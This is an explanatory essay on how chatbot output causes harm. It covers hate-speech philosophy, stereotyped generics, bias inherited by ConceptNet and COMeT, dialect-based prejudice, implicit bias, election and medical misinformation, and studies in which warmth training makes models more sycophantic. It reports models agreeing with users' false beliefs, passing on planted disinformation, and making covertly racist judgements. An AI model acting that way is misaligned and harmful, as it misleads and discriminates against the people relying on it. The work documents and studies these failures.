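The table treats offense and harm as different things, but some philosophers argue that hateful speech harms people as well as upsetting them. One of the best known is Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher at New York University, who defends the hate speech laws of countries such as Germany, Canada and Denmark in *Dignity and Defamation*. He compares hate speech to libel, because a poster that describes a whole minority as criminals damages the standing of everyone in it, much as an ordinary libel damages one person's reputation. Waldron thinks that people in a decent society can go about their lives with the assurance that others accept them as equals, and that visible expressions of hatred undermine this assurance. He regards the loss of assurance as a harm in its own right, so he doesn't rest his case on evidence that the laws reduce violence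 or discrimination.

Waldron's argument makes it implausible to treat hate speech as merely offensive, but he is careful to separate offense from harm. In *The Harm in Hate Speech* (2012), he argues that a newspaper cartoon depicting a religious leader as a terrorist may cause offense without being a libelous attack on a group's dignity, and that the law should leave it alone. He also dislikes the term "hate speech", partly because it suggests a problem with vocabulary. He is concerned about a lasting public message that members of some group are "not worthy of equal citizenship". A leaflet can convey that message without slurs, so if Waldron is right, a measure of offensive wording will miss some of the harm he describes.

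Applying this to chatbots requires caution. *Hate Speech, Dignity and Self-Respect*, a reply to Waldron, objects that people's standing as citizens has many sources besides speech, which makes it harder to say how much damage a given leaflet does. Waldron's argument is also about publication, and an answer in a private chat isn't part of the visible environment he wants to protect, although it can become part of it if a user prints it or posts it online.

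Rae Langton, a philosopher at Cambridge, challenges the claim that harm is always an effect of speech. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2012), she argues that a notice reserving a building for white people ranks black people as inferior and legitimates discrimination by white people, in addition to leading to bad treatment later. Related acts, on her account, can deprive people of powers such as voting. On this view, the speech can itself be an act of subordination, at the second level of speech act theory. Howard describes a parallel argument that pornography silences women by altering the force of the word "no", apart from any rape it inspires.

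Langton's account requires the speaker to have authority. A tennis umpire who calls "fault" decides the point, but a passer-by who shouts the same word does not. It is an open question whether a chatbot has such authority. *How to Get a Norm from a Speech Act* (Langton, 2015) lists a quack doctor among the speakers who can have authority. A quack presumably gets his authority from patients who believe in him, and a chatbot might get some from users who trust its advice. If so, polite and confident answers would seem to have more authority than abusive ones.

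If Langton is right, Corvi and colleagues go too far when they count all harm as an effect. Their account comes close to hers in practice, because they treat the entrenchment of a hierarchy as happening at the moment of output. The distinction between wording and content holds whether or not she is right. A notice that says "whites only" contains no rude word, and adding "please" and "thank you" would not make it less subordinating. But any suggestion that offensive speech is usually harmless has to be dropped. A racist tirade can both offend people and damage their standing, so it belongs in the top left of the table.

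### Widening the word "toxicity"

Defining toxicity as harm of every kind would also avoid the distinction. The term "knowledge toxicity" is a step in that direction. Nobody can prove such a definition wrong, since people may define a technical term however they like. A single broad word may also be convenient in a law or company policy that makes someone responsible for everything a chatbot produces.

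Corvi and colleagues distinguish between defining a concept precisely and building an instrument that measures it. Changing the definition does not change the instrument. Suppose a model gives 40 insults and 60 polite but harmful answers in a set of 1,000, and its developer removes 36 of the insults. Toxicity has fallen by 90% under the narrow definition, which counts only the insults, but by 36%, from 100 answers to 64, under the broad one, which counts both. A developer who adopts the broad definition but keeps using a classifier that detects only insults will report the 90%, and readers will assume it also covers harms such as false medical advice.

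A broad definition would also need subdivisions. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021), a survey by researchers mostly at the AI company DeepMind, lists 21 risks in six areas. Toxic language is one of the 21 risks and shares an area with stereotypes. Misinformation, malicious use and information hazards, such as leaks of private data, each have a separate area.

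These divisions are useful because the risks have different origins and may need different remedies. Models leak private data because it was in their training text, so developers can remove it from there. Misinformation arises partly because the statistical methods used to train models are poorly suited to telling correct statements from incorrect ones, and deleting names and addresses would not reduce it. A remedy for one risk can even worsen another. Weidinger and colleagues warn that measures against toxic speech can make a model work less well for some social groups. If both risks were grouped under a single heading, a developer could count this as an improvement without noticing that the model had become worse for those groups.

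People can define "toxicity" broadly or narrowly, but anyone trying to measure or fix these problems still has to distinguish offensive wording from other harms. It is clearer to use "toxicity" only for the wording and to name the other harms separately.

### Harm depends on the reader

The hard cases also raise the possibility that no output is harmful in itself, because the same words can harm one reader and help another. If so, the columns of the table describe nothing real. The advice about antibiotics will not fool a pharmacist, and a medical teacher might use it to illustrate a common mistake. Speech act theory lends this view some support. Corvi and colleagues accept that an utterance can have an unlimited number of effects, which can't always be predicted from the utterance or its context.

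This is a good objection to treating harm as a fixed property of a text, but we call many things harmful because of what they are likely to do. Howard's examples of speech that the law may uncontroversially restrict include labeling a drug as safe when its side effects can be fatal. The label is dangerous even while the bottle is on the shelf, though it will hurt nobody if nobody takes the drug.

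For a chatbot answer, a rough version of this idea is:

Expected harm = number of readers × share who act on the answer × average damage to each person who acts

Suppose 10,000 people with colds read the advice about antibiotics and 2% follow it, resulting in 200 unnecessary courses of treatment. If the readers are 10,000 pharmacists and none follows it, the expected harm is zero. These figures are invented, and in practice the share of readers who act is often the hardest to estimate. The formula also leaves out harm to people other than the reader, which is the main concern when someone asks for help making a weapon. Nor does it include the kind of harm Langton describes, which does not depend on what a reader does later.

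Offense, like harm, depends on the reader. The raters studied by Goyal and colleagues disagreed with one another, but average ratings are still useful. If harm were unreal because it depends on the reader, toxicity would be unreal too.

The objection does require "harmful content" to mean content that is likely to harm someone, given who will probably read it and what they will probably do with it. Judging that takes information about the audience as well as the text. A public health chatbot and a training tool for pharmacists could reasonably have different rules about the same false sentence, even though its toxicity score would be the same in both.

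## Stereotypes stated as common sense

A stereotyped inference is a conclusion about a person or group that a speaker draws from a generalization about the group and presents as common sense. An example is the polite advice that a niece should choose nursing because women are naturally caring. Readers who already accept the generalization may not notice that the advice depends on it.

An older definition treats stereotypes as fixed, overgeneralized beliefs about groups. Corvi and colleagues object that this does not specify how stereotyping appears in language, and they define it as something a text does. A text stereotypes a group when it presents the members as similar to one another and different from outsiders, and treats some characteristic as a mark of genuine membership. Their example, "Gay men are not very masculine", implies a contrast with straight men and suggests that a masculine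 gay man is a less genuine member of his group. The advice about nursing also fits this definition, because it presents women as alike in being caring and a woman who would rather design bridges as an exception.

The definition covers flattering and neutral generalizations as well as hostile ones. Corvi and colleagues mention benevolent sexism, which praises women in ways that confine them, and the model minority myth, which credits an ethnic group with unusual diligence or success. Such praise can do harm. If a teacher believes that children from some group are naturally good at mathematics, a struggling child from that group may wait longer for help. A search for negative language will miss these stereotypes.

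### Sentences that survive their exceptions

Many stereotypes are expressed as generics, sentences such as "lawyers are dishonest" that generalize about a group without indicating how many members they apply to. *Linguistic stereotyping in natural language* notes that a single boy who ignores toy trucks disproves "All boys play with trucks", but "Boys play with trucks" remains acceptable.

It would be natural to assume that a generic just means "most". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generic Generalizations* gives examples that rule this out:

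| Sentence | Share of the group with the property | Do people accept it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ticks carry Lyme disease | About 1% | Yes |
| Ducks lay eggs | Only mature females | Yes |
| Ducks are female | More than the share that lay eggs | No |
| Humans are right-handed | Over 90% | No |

The philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie has proposed that people accept a generic even when few members of a kind have the property, if the property is dangerous or seems characteristic of the kind. In her account, exceptions also matter less when they merely lack the property, like ticks without Lyme disease, than when they have a definite alternative, like people who are left-handed rather than right-handed. This second part needs more testing. But if Leslie is right, "lawyers are dishonest" is likely to persist, because people want to be warned about dishonesty and an honest lawyer merely lacks the fault. A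 few notorious cases may be enough to keep people repeating it, and fact-checkers have no agreed percentage of dishonest lawyers that would make it true.

Readers tend to take generics as strong claims. *Generic Generalizations* describes experiments in which people often accepted a generic about an unfamiliar animal when 50%, 30% or even 10% of the animals had the property. When other people read the generic first and then estimated the percentage, their answers often reached 100%. A writer who has seen a trait in one case out of ten can therefore write a generic that leads readers to expect it in nearly every case. People's estimates are more realistic for familiar kinds, so the effect is probably weaker for lawyers than for invented animals.

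Generics can also lead people to essentialize a group, which means thinking of its members as sharing a deep underlying nature. Rhodes, Leslie and Tworek (2012) told four-year-olds and adults about a made-up group of people who differed in race, ethnicity, age and sex, so that nothing visible united them. Both children and adults began to essentialize the group after hearing generic sentences about it. In a further study, the researchers led parents to essentialize the group, and these parents used more generics when they discussed it with their children. Parents can therefore pass the belief on to their children without anyone stating it.

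A later experiment weakens the case for linking generics to essences. Noyes and Keil (2020), in *There is no privileged link between kinds and essences early in development*, taught 240 American children aged 4 to 9 about a new social group, using generics about either biological or cultural properties. The children always concluded that the properties were not accidental, but the youngest attributed them to upbringing, while the older ones chose between nature and upbringing according to the kind of property. A generic by itself may therefore convey only that a trait is stable. The advice to the niece goes further because the word "naturally" attributes the trait to an essence.

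Adding words like "many" or "most" to generics may help less than expected. *Generic Generalizations* cites studies in which adults and preschoolers often remembered sentences with such words as generics but did not make the opposite mistake.

### When the generalization is accurate

Some generalizations about groups have good statistics behind them, and it seems wrong to call a chatbot biased for repeating a fact. Consider an invented town where 1,000 women and 1,000 men have jobs, and 40 of the women and 5 of the men are nurses. Three sentences about the town need quite different evidence:

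| Sentence | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| "About 89% of nurses here are women." | A count of the nurses |
| "Women are naturally suited to nursing." | Research into why the count came out this way |
| "Your niece should become a nurse." | Information about the niece |

The count is accurate, and a chatbot should be free to report it, but it gives little support to the advice. Although 89% of nurses are women, only 4% of working women are nurses. These figures are easy to confuse, and confusing them makes the advice seem much better supported than it is.

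Statistics about groups do help with some predictions. If someone has to guess which of two strangers in this town is a nurse, and knows only that one is a man and the other a woman, the woman is the better guess. That prediction is sound, so any objection to using the statistic has to be about fairness. There is no need to guess from the niece's sex, because her family can describe her interests, which include science. The statistic records what jobs adults now hold, which may partly reflect the advice they got as children.

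Sally Haslanger, a philosopher at MIT, makes a related point about the sentence "women are submissive". In a society where most women defer to men on important decisions, it might count as true. Haslanger still objects to saying it because it can mislead people about causes. It suggests that women defer by nature, when social circumstances may have caused their deference and could change.

Deshpande, Ruiter and colleagues (2022) found the boundary between stereotypes and cultural knowledge so unclear that they treated the two terms as interchangeable in *StereoKG*. They collected Reddit and Twitter posts about five nationalities and five religious positions, looking for questions that begin with phrases such as "Why are" followed by the name of a group. People who ask such questions take the generalization for granted and ask only for the reason. The collection has 4,722 entries, ranging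 from French people and croissants to atheists being obnoxious. Three students from different cultural backgrounds rated 100 of the entries. Although people online had presented these generalizations as common knowledge, the students had on average heard only 21% of them before, and their belief in them averaged 1.36 on a scale from 0 to 4.

### Common sense in databases

Before chatbots, researchers built databases to supply AI systems with everyday knowledge, such as what an umbrella is for. *Lawyers are Dishonest?* (Mehrabi, Zhou et al., 2021) examined two of them for prejudice. ConceptNet grew out of a project that asked web users to contribute commonsense statements, and it stores them as triples of two terms and a relation. One triple links "lawyer" to "dishonest", and another lists brainwashing as a use of a church. GenericsKB holds whole sentences from public websites, including "Lawyers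 are registered menace to society".

The team used a list of 329 target words for nationalities and origins, genders, religions and professions. They turned each relevant triple into a sentence and ran two classifiers on the sentences from both databases, one for sentiment and one for regard. Sentiment is the emotional tone of a text. Regard, a measure that another group introduced in 2019, estimates how favorably a text portrays the people it mentions. The two can disagree, as in "The lawyer was delighted with the bribe", which has a cheerful word in it but makes the lawyer look bad. Before running the classifiers, the team masked the names of groups so that bias in a classifier against a name could not distort the results.

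For a target t in a set of statements S, the overgeneralization score is a percentage:

O⁻(S, t) = 100 × (statements about t with a negative label) / (all statements about t)

O⁻ is the percentage of statements about a group that a classifier labels negative, and O⁺ is the percentage it labels positive. If a database has 200 statements about lawyers and the classifier labels 30 negative, O⁻ for lawyers is 15. Mehrabi and colleagues call negative overgeneralization prejudice and positive overgeneralization favoritism.

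In ConceptNet, 4.5% of more than 100,000 statements were positive or negative by sentiment and 3.4% by regard. In GenericsKB, with about 30,000 statements, the figures were 36.5% and 38.6%. Results varied widely by group. Statements about chief executives leaned toward favoritism and those about politicians toward prejudice, while statements about psychologists scored high on both. Statements about Muslims were negative at a high rate. For one target in GenericsKB, the classifier labeled every statement negative, although this can easily happen when a database has only a few sentences about a group.

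These percentages measure polarity, which is only a proxy for stereotyping. "Some lawyers cheat their clients" might well be labeled negative, even though it doesn't generalize about all lawyers. The percentages also leave out neutral stereotypes, which score zero.

To check the classifiers, the team paid people to label more than 4,500 statements as prejudice, favoritism or neutral. They also tried a simple list of biased words. The results below compare the three methods with the human labels for prejudice in ConceptNet. Precision is the share of flagged statements that people also called prejudiced.

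| Method | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 0.105 | 0.470 |
| Sentiment classifier | 0.264 | 0.531 |
| Regard classifier | 0.698 | 0.342 |

The keyword list missed almost nine out of ten prejudiced statements. Most of them evidently contained no word that someone would think to put on such a list. The regard classifier found about 70% of the prejudiced statements, but roughly two of every three statements it flagged were not prejudiced.

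Dividing recall by precision gives the number of statements a method flags for each one that people consider prejudiced. For regard, this is 0.698 / 0.342, or about 2.0, in ConceptNet and about 2.4 in GenericsKB. Regard therefore overestimates prejudice in both databases, though its count of favoritism is close to the human count. The error is similar for the two databases, so it can't explain the tenfold gap between them. A more likely reason is that ConceptNet contains many plain definitions, such as that an American is a citizen of America.

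The human labels are not beyond dispute either. Agreement between the raters was 0.50 for GenericsKB and 0.38 for ConceptNet, where 1 is perfect.

### How a model inherits them

COMeT is a language model that generates new commonsense statements. Its makers fine-tuned an early GPT model on ConceptNet. Mehrabi and colleagues gave it each target word with each of 34 relations and kept the ten most likely completions, about 112,000 statements in all. The model completed "Mexican causes" with "poverty" and "Muslim causes" with "terrorism".

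On average, about 25% of COMeT's statements about a religious group expressed negative regard. In ConceptNet, the share did not exceed about 17% for any target in any category. COMeT seems to have both inherited and amplified the prejudice, although the comparison is not quite fair. The test required the model to complete every relation, including "Muslim causes", whereas contributors to ConceptNet could leave an entry blank.

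The team tried to remedy this by removing every ConceptNet triple with a positive or negative label and retraining COMeT on the rest. They then asked people to rate 3,000 statements from the original and retrained models.

| | Original COMeT | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral statements, by regard | 78.2% | 78.6% |
| Neutral statements, by human rating | 55.8% | 60.5% |
| Quality, by human rating | 55.8 | 49.9 |

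In human ratings, filtering raised neutrality by 4.7 percentage points and lowered quality by 5.9 points. The loss of quality is understandable, because a filter that removes every favorable or unfavorable statement also removes sound ones, such as statements that nurses help people or that soldiers can die in wars. The gain in neutrality may have been small because the underlying GPT model had already learned from a large body of ordinary text, which was not filtered.

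COMeT is a small and old model, and current chatbots don't depend on ConceptNet. But they do learn from web pages, which also supplied text for GenericsKB. Developers use human feedback to discourage prejudiced answers, which may remove the associations or may only stop the chatbots from stating them.

### The same words in two dialects

*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tested language models for racial prejudice without mentioning race. The researchers adapted a technique from linguistics in which people hear the same speaker in two languages or dialects and judge the speaker's character. They gave the models tweets in African American English and in Standardized American English. One setting used 2,019 tweets with translations, such as a tweet beginning "I be so happy when I wake up" and its translation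 beginning "I am so happy when I wake up".

The team put each tweet into a prompt such as "a person who says [tweet] tends to be" and recorded the probability the model gave various adjectives as the next word. If "lazy" is more probable after the African American English version, the model associates the dialect with laziness. They tested 12 versions of five models, the newest being GPT-4 from 2023.

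In a series of studies that began in 1933, Americans chose from a list the five adjectives that best described an ethnic group. The models' associations with African American English were more negative than any stereotypes about African Americans recorded in those studies, and were closest to the ones from the 1930s. "Ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid" were among the strongest associations for the three older models. When asked explicitly about African Americans, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave only positive adjectives, such as "brilliant".

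The dialect also affected the models' decisions. They tended to match speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs, such as cook or guard, and speakers of Standardized American English with jobs such as professor or economist. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant, the models convicted 68.7% of the time when the tweet was in African American English and 62.1% when it was not. For defendants guilty of first-degree murder, the models chose death over life in prison 27.7% of the time when the tweet was in African American English and 22.8% when it was not.

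No court decides cases on one tweet, so the percentages can't predict outcomes in real cases. But a tweet about bad dreams has no bearing on guilt in either dialect, so the difference between dialects has no legitimate explanation. Hofmann and colleagues also tested Appalachian English and text with random errors, to see whether the models mark down any nonstandard writing. They concluded that this tendency could not adequately explain the results.

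Human feedback improved what the models said openly and did little else. Comparing GPT-3, which had no such training, with GPT-3.5, the team rated the adjectives from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive):

| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Asked about African Americans | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Given text in African American English | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The change in the first row is large, but the change in the second could be due to chance. The two models may also differ in other ways, so feedback may not be the only cause. Larger models processed the dialect better and showed less prejudice when the question named the group, but they showed more prejudice against the dialect's speakers. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that people recognize overt racism easily, so developers filter it out of training data and raters mark it down. Common feedback datasets had no examples that would teach a model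 to treat the two dialects equally.

### Passing the explicit test

The gap between what a model states about a group and what it associates with the group extends beyond dialect. In *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024 preprint, published in *PNAS* in 2025), Bai and colleagues ran GPT-4 on three leading bias benchmarks and found no bias. They then drew on psychology's Implicit Association Test, which measures how readily people connect social groups with other concepts and is designed to bypass the deliberation that lets them give a respectable answer.

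Implicit bias in language models can be tested with a word association task. The model gets two names, such as John and Sara, and a list of words such as "professional", "baby" and "kitchen", and has to pair each word with a name. In its summary of the results, *Could you be wrong* (2025) reports that most of the models tested gave biased pairings even though they passed explicit tests of bias. The biases concerned race and sex, among other things.

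The task leaves a model little room to be neutral. It has to pair "kitchen" with somebody, and even a person with no prejudice would know which answer fits the stereotype. Bai and colleagues decline to draw conclusions about the mechanism behind the bias or to liken the models to people. Still, according to *Cross-Language Bias Examination in Large Language Models* (2025), a model's score on the task predicts how it behaves when it has to make choices. The same paper cites research by Zhao and colleagues in which techniques for removing explicit bias sometimes left implicit bias unchanged.

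Newer models often work through a problem in writing before they answer. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that this reasoning reduces implicit bias, though only selectively. The reason may be that the biased associations come from the statistics of ordinary text. The paper notes that much simpler programs, which represent a word by the other words that tend to occur near it, show associations resembling those of human test-takers. If so, a quick answer would draw on these associations directly, while reasoning first would give the model a chance to correct them.

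A follow-up question can have a similar effect. *Could you be wrong* reports that ChatGPT, when asked the title question after a biased set of pairings, immediately pointed out the bias. This only works if the user suspects a problem, and someone who has just read plausible advice about a niece's career has no particular reason to ask.

Hofmann and colleagues and Bai and colleagues tested models that are now several generations old, so their exact figures should not be applied to today's chatbots. But the basic pattern has persisted, and the 2026 paper still describes models designed to be explicitly unbiased as reliably showing implicit bias on tests of this kind. Hospitals and clinics are adopting language models for triage and patient education, as *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* notes, and a small difference in treatment there could affect many people.

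### Bias that no single answer reveals

Suppose the chatbot leaves out its remark about women and writes, "Has she thought about nursing? It's a rewarding career for someone who likes science." This is reasonable advice. If the chatbot suggests nursing for 30 of 100 nieces and for 5 of 100 nephews with the same interests, something is wrong, but a reader could not point to a stereotype in any of the 35 messages.

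The imaginary trials have the same feature. A conviction after a tweet in African American English looks just like a conviction after any other tweet. The prejudice consists in the difference between 68.7% and 62.1%, which amounts to 66 extra convictions in every 1,000 cases. Detecting it takes a large sample. For two rates p₁ and p₂, a standard formula gives the number of independent cases needed in each group for an 80% chance of finding the difference at the usual 5% significance level:

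n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With these two rates, n is about 810. A reviewer who reads 50 verdicts in each dialect will probably find nothing and might conclude in good faith that the model is fair.

A single sentence praising "us" is very weak evidence of bias, so researchers generate many outputs and measure how often such sentences occur. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) had 77 language models complete sentences that began with phrases such as "We are". Overall, the completions from nearly all the base models, and from some models that had gone through further training, favored the speaker's own group and disparaged outsiders.

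Corvi and colleagues acknowledge that their definition deals with particular outputs and would need adapting to cover distributions like these. The same limit applies to any filter that examines one answer at a time. However well it classifies the suggestion about nursing, it can't see what the chatbot would have written about a nephew. Somebody has to ask both questions many times and compare the answers.

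## False claims in polite and confident prose

Misinformation is any false or misleading claim, whether or not anyone intends to deceive. Disinformation is misinformation that somebody invents or spreads in order to deceive. A pharmacist who misreads a label and tells a customer to take twice the safe dose has made an honest error, while a rival who gives the same advice to ruin the drug's reputation is spreading disinformation. The customer is in equal danger either way. Some researchers use the term "misinformation" loosely. *Medical Misinformation in AI-Assisted Self-Diagnosis*, for example, applies it to inaccurate content, conspiracy theories and false claims alike.

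Chatbots are hard to fit into this scheme because it is doubtful that they intend anything, so any intention to deceive has to come from people. A false answer that nobody wanted is an error, and many such errors are hallucinations, false statements that a model generates without anyone asking for them. Roustan and Bastardot (2025), in *The Clinicians' Guide to Large Language Models*, trace hallucinations to both the training data and the way models build text piece by piece.

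Disinformation gets into a chatbot's answers when a user asks for it or somebody plants it where the chatbot will find it. Modi (2026) tested the safeguards of six consumer chatbots against requests for health disinformation. Claude and ChatGPT resisted every type of prompt, while Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Gemini showed substantial weaknesses. Planted claims are harder to guard against. According to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), campaigns and influence operations now write material so that chatbots will repeat it. The chatbot's developer may then pass on a deception without knowing it.

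### A claim and its opposite

"Antibiotics will clear up your cold" is false, and "Antibiotics won't clear up your cold" is true. The two sentences are equally polite and equally confident, so a check that responds only to tone must give them the same score. Suppose someone runs such a check on many pairs like this one, and it flags a share q of the pairs. It then catches a share q of the false claims, but it also flags a share q of the true ones:

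Accuracy = ½ × q + ½ × (1 − q) = ½

No threshold does better than chance. A real classifier also responds to the words, so it may give the two sentences slightly different scores. But to get the difference right, it would need to have learned something about antibiotics, and ratings of rude comments are a poor source of that knowledge.

The style of human writing gives some evidence of its accuracy. A web page that promises a miracle cure in capital letters is less likely to be accurate than a hospital's page, because careless or dishonest people write more pages of the first kind. Style is much weaker evidence in chatbot answers, because the same model writes true and false answers in the same fluent style.

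The truth of a sentence can also depend on facts outside it. "You can register to vote online until Monday" may be correct in one state and wrong in another, and a deadline that was correct for the last election may be out of date for this one.

### Falsehoods that people repeat

Models learn many of their false claims from people. In 2021 Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published TruthfulQA, a test of 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception or superstition. One question is whether coughing can stop a heart attack. The best model they tested answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for people. The largest models were generally the least truthful, although larger models usually do better on other tests.

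Models repeat false claims because pretraining rewards them for predicting what people write. If 70 of every 100 web pages about a folk remedy recommended it and the other 30 warned that it didn't work, a model that matched these pages perfectly would recommend the remedy 70% of the time. A larger model learns the myth more faithfully than a small one, which might never learn it at all.

Since that result, developers have used fine-tuning to discourage well-known myths, and larger models no longer seem to be at a disadvantage. In a 2026 study of medical misinformation, models with more parameters generally accepted fewer false claims. But fine-tuning can only target falsehoods that somebody has noticed, so models may still repeat obscure or recent ones.

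### Seven chatbots on how to vote

Voting rules make a good test because official answers exist and a mistake can keep someone from voting. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, Dewey Square Group, working for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, put real voters' questions to seven chatbots: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity, and Google Search's AI Mode and AI Overviews. NPR reports that 13.9% of October's answers about voting logistics were inaccurate or outdated. Errors in 5.9% of answers could have misled a voter into missing a deadline, going on the wrong day or skipping a required step.

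The results depended more on the chatbot than on the question. Claude gave wrong or outdated voting information one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. If all seven chatbots answered the same number of these questions, the other four were wrong only about 7% of the time on average. When someone asked how to vote in Michigan's 4th congressional district, Claude gave deadlines for registering online and by mail that were later than the real ones. Nothing in an answer like this would make a reader suspect that the dates are wrong.

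Anthropic, which makes Claude, replied that some key safeguards may have been inactive because the researchers ran part of the test through an interface for software developers. The nonprofit said it had compared this interface with the ordinary website and found similar results. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections.

It is hard to tell whether chatbots are getting better at this. In early 2024, election officials and AI researchers rated more than half of the answers from five models as inaccurate and 40% as harmful, according to Associated Press' *Chatbots' inaccurate, misleading responses about U.S. elections* (2024). Google's Gemini responded that no voting precinct existed for a ZIP code in Philadelphia. The 2026 error rate is far lower, but the questions, chatbots and raters were different. On news questions, ten leading chatbots returned false claims 35%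 of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier, according to NewsGuard tests cited in The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026).

Answers can mislead without containing a false sentence. The States United Democracy Center found that ChatGPT and Google AI often gave incomplete answers to common voter questions and sent people to their state's official election website less than half the time. A voter who gets the correct polling hours but not the registration deadline may lose the chance to vote.

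The most promising remedy is to replace the model's answer with one from a maintained source. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes a partnership with Democracy Works to display voting locations and registration rules when people ask about them.

### Hospital notes and Reddit posts

A large study in *The Lancet Digital Health* tested whether the style of a medical claim affects how models handle it. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2026) used three kinds of text: real hospital discharge notes, each with one false recommendation inserted by two physicians; 140 examples of misinformation that physicians selected from more than 760 posts on public forums; and 300 short clinical scenarios. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) reports that the study tested 20 models, but *Can Medical AI Lie?*, the announcement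 from Mount Sinai, the hospital group behind the study, reports nine.

The basic prompt asked the models to identify medically incorrect or fabricated information, but they still accepted about 32% of the false claims overall. They accepted almost 47% of the false claims in hospital notes and 9% of those in Reddit posts. One altered note advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed esophagus to drink cold milk, and several models treated this as ordinary medical guidance.

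Eyal Klang, who co-led the research, concluded in the Mount Sinai announcement that the models respond more to a claim's wording than to its accuracy. The comparison between notes and posts can't establish this by itself, because the two sets contained different claims. The forum posts included well-known rumors and some bizarre advice, such as the rectal use of garlic, which a model may have seen people debunk many times. The false sentence in each hospital note was new and surrounded by genuine ones. Isolating the effect of style would require presenting the same claim, such as the advice about cold milk, as both a hospital note and a Reddit post.

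Another part of the study tests the effect of presentation more directly, because it kept the claim fixed and changed the argument around it. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* presented each case again with ten kinds of faulty reasoning. An appeal to popularity, which argues that a claim is true because many people believe it, reduced acceptance to about one in eight. An appeal to authority increased it. A typical example began "I'm a senior clinician and I endorse this recommendation as valid". The endorsement did not make the claims any truer, so this is good evidence that presentation affects the models' judgment.

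Larger models tended to accept fewer false claims, but not reliably. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters accepted more than 45% of the false claims on average, while those with more than 30 billion typically accepted less than 25%. The worst model accepted 63.6%. OpenAI's GPT models were the least susceptible.

*Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* uses the term "clinical language shielding" for false health claims that gain credibility from medical vocabulary, and it cites the study by Omar and colleagues as evidence. The idea is plausible, but it also concerns human readers, and the study tested only models. The results show that a false claim in a patient's record can pass through a chatbot into a summary or advice, but not how many patients or doctors would believe it.

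### Training five models to be warm

Developers increasingly want chatbots to sound friendly. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, of the Oxford Internet Institute, tested whether this affects accuracy. They published their results first in a preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), and then in *Nature*, in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026).

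They began with 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT, containing 3,667 replies. They had already removed unsuitable content with Detoxify, an open toxicity classifier, so offensive wording was not the problem. They then instructed OpenAI's GPT-4o to rewrite each reply to sound like a close, supportive friend while leaving the facts unchanged. They checked a sample of 50 rewrites and fine-tuned five models on the collection: GPT-4o itself, two Llama models from Meta, one model from Mistral and one from the Qwen family.

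To confirm that the training had made the models warmer, the researchers used a score that compares a text's probability after a phrase such as "My friend said" with its probability after one such as "The stranger said". Human raters also judged the new models' answers to be warmer.

The team compared each warm model with its original on four sets of questions with checkable answers: TruthfulQA, general trivia, medical exam questions and questions about conspiracy theories. GPT-4o graded the answers, and the researchers checked a sample of its grades against human judgments. Errors increased by 8.6 percentage points on the medical questions, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. These increases are large relative to the original models' error rates, which were between 4% and 35%.

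The difference also depended on what else the user wrote:

| User's message | Extra errors by the warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Question alone | 7.4 |
| Question with admiration or deference toward the model | 5.2 |
| Question with sadness | 11.9 |
| Question with a false belief | 11.0 |
| Question with a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The paper's summary gives a range of 10 to 30 points, but the averages are 10 points or lower. The larger figures therefore describe the worse cases, not what a typical user should expect.

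Agreeing with a user's mistaken belief is a form of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they seem to want to hear. In the team's illustration, a user feels down and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model gently corrects the user, while the warm model sympathizes and agrees. In the preprint's sample of real outputs, a warm Llama model wrote that it was "so glad" someone had asked about vegetarian food, then said that many store-bought products can contain hidden meat.

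Further tests examined other explanations for the errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals on broad knowledge and school mathematics, except for the smallest Llama model, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often, so a developer who ran only these standard tests would probably have missed the increase in errors. Warm answers were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average increase in errors only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

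In the most important control, the team rewrote the same conversations in a cold style (direct, concise and emotionally neutral) and trained three of the models on them. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. If training on these conversations were itself harmful, the cold models should have got worse too.

### Warmth or the training data?

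Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that this experiment lacked a crucial comparison. Nobody had trained a model on the original replies with their tone unchanged. With such a neutral version, the total loss splits into two parts:

Warm error − original error = (neutral error − original error) + (warm error − neutral error)

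The first bracket is the effect of further training on these conversations, and the second is the effect of the warm tone. Shi and colleagues measured both. They rebuilt the collection at about ten times the size, with 15,870 conversations, and trained three models of about 8 billion parameters. Averaging their published scores on trivia, TruthfulQA and medical exam questions, which the Oxford team had also used, gives these accuracies:

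| Model | Original | Neutral training | Warm training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 66.3% | 62.0% | 60.3% |
| Qwen | 67.3% | 61.7% | 61.0% |
| DeepSeek | 63.3% | 54.3% | 58.0% |

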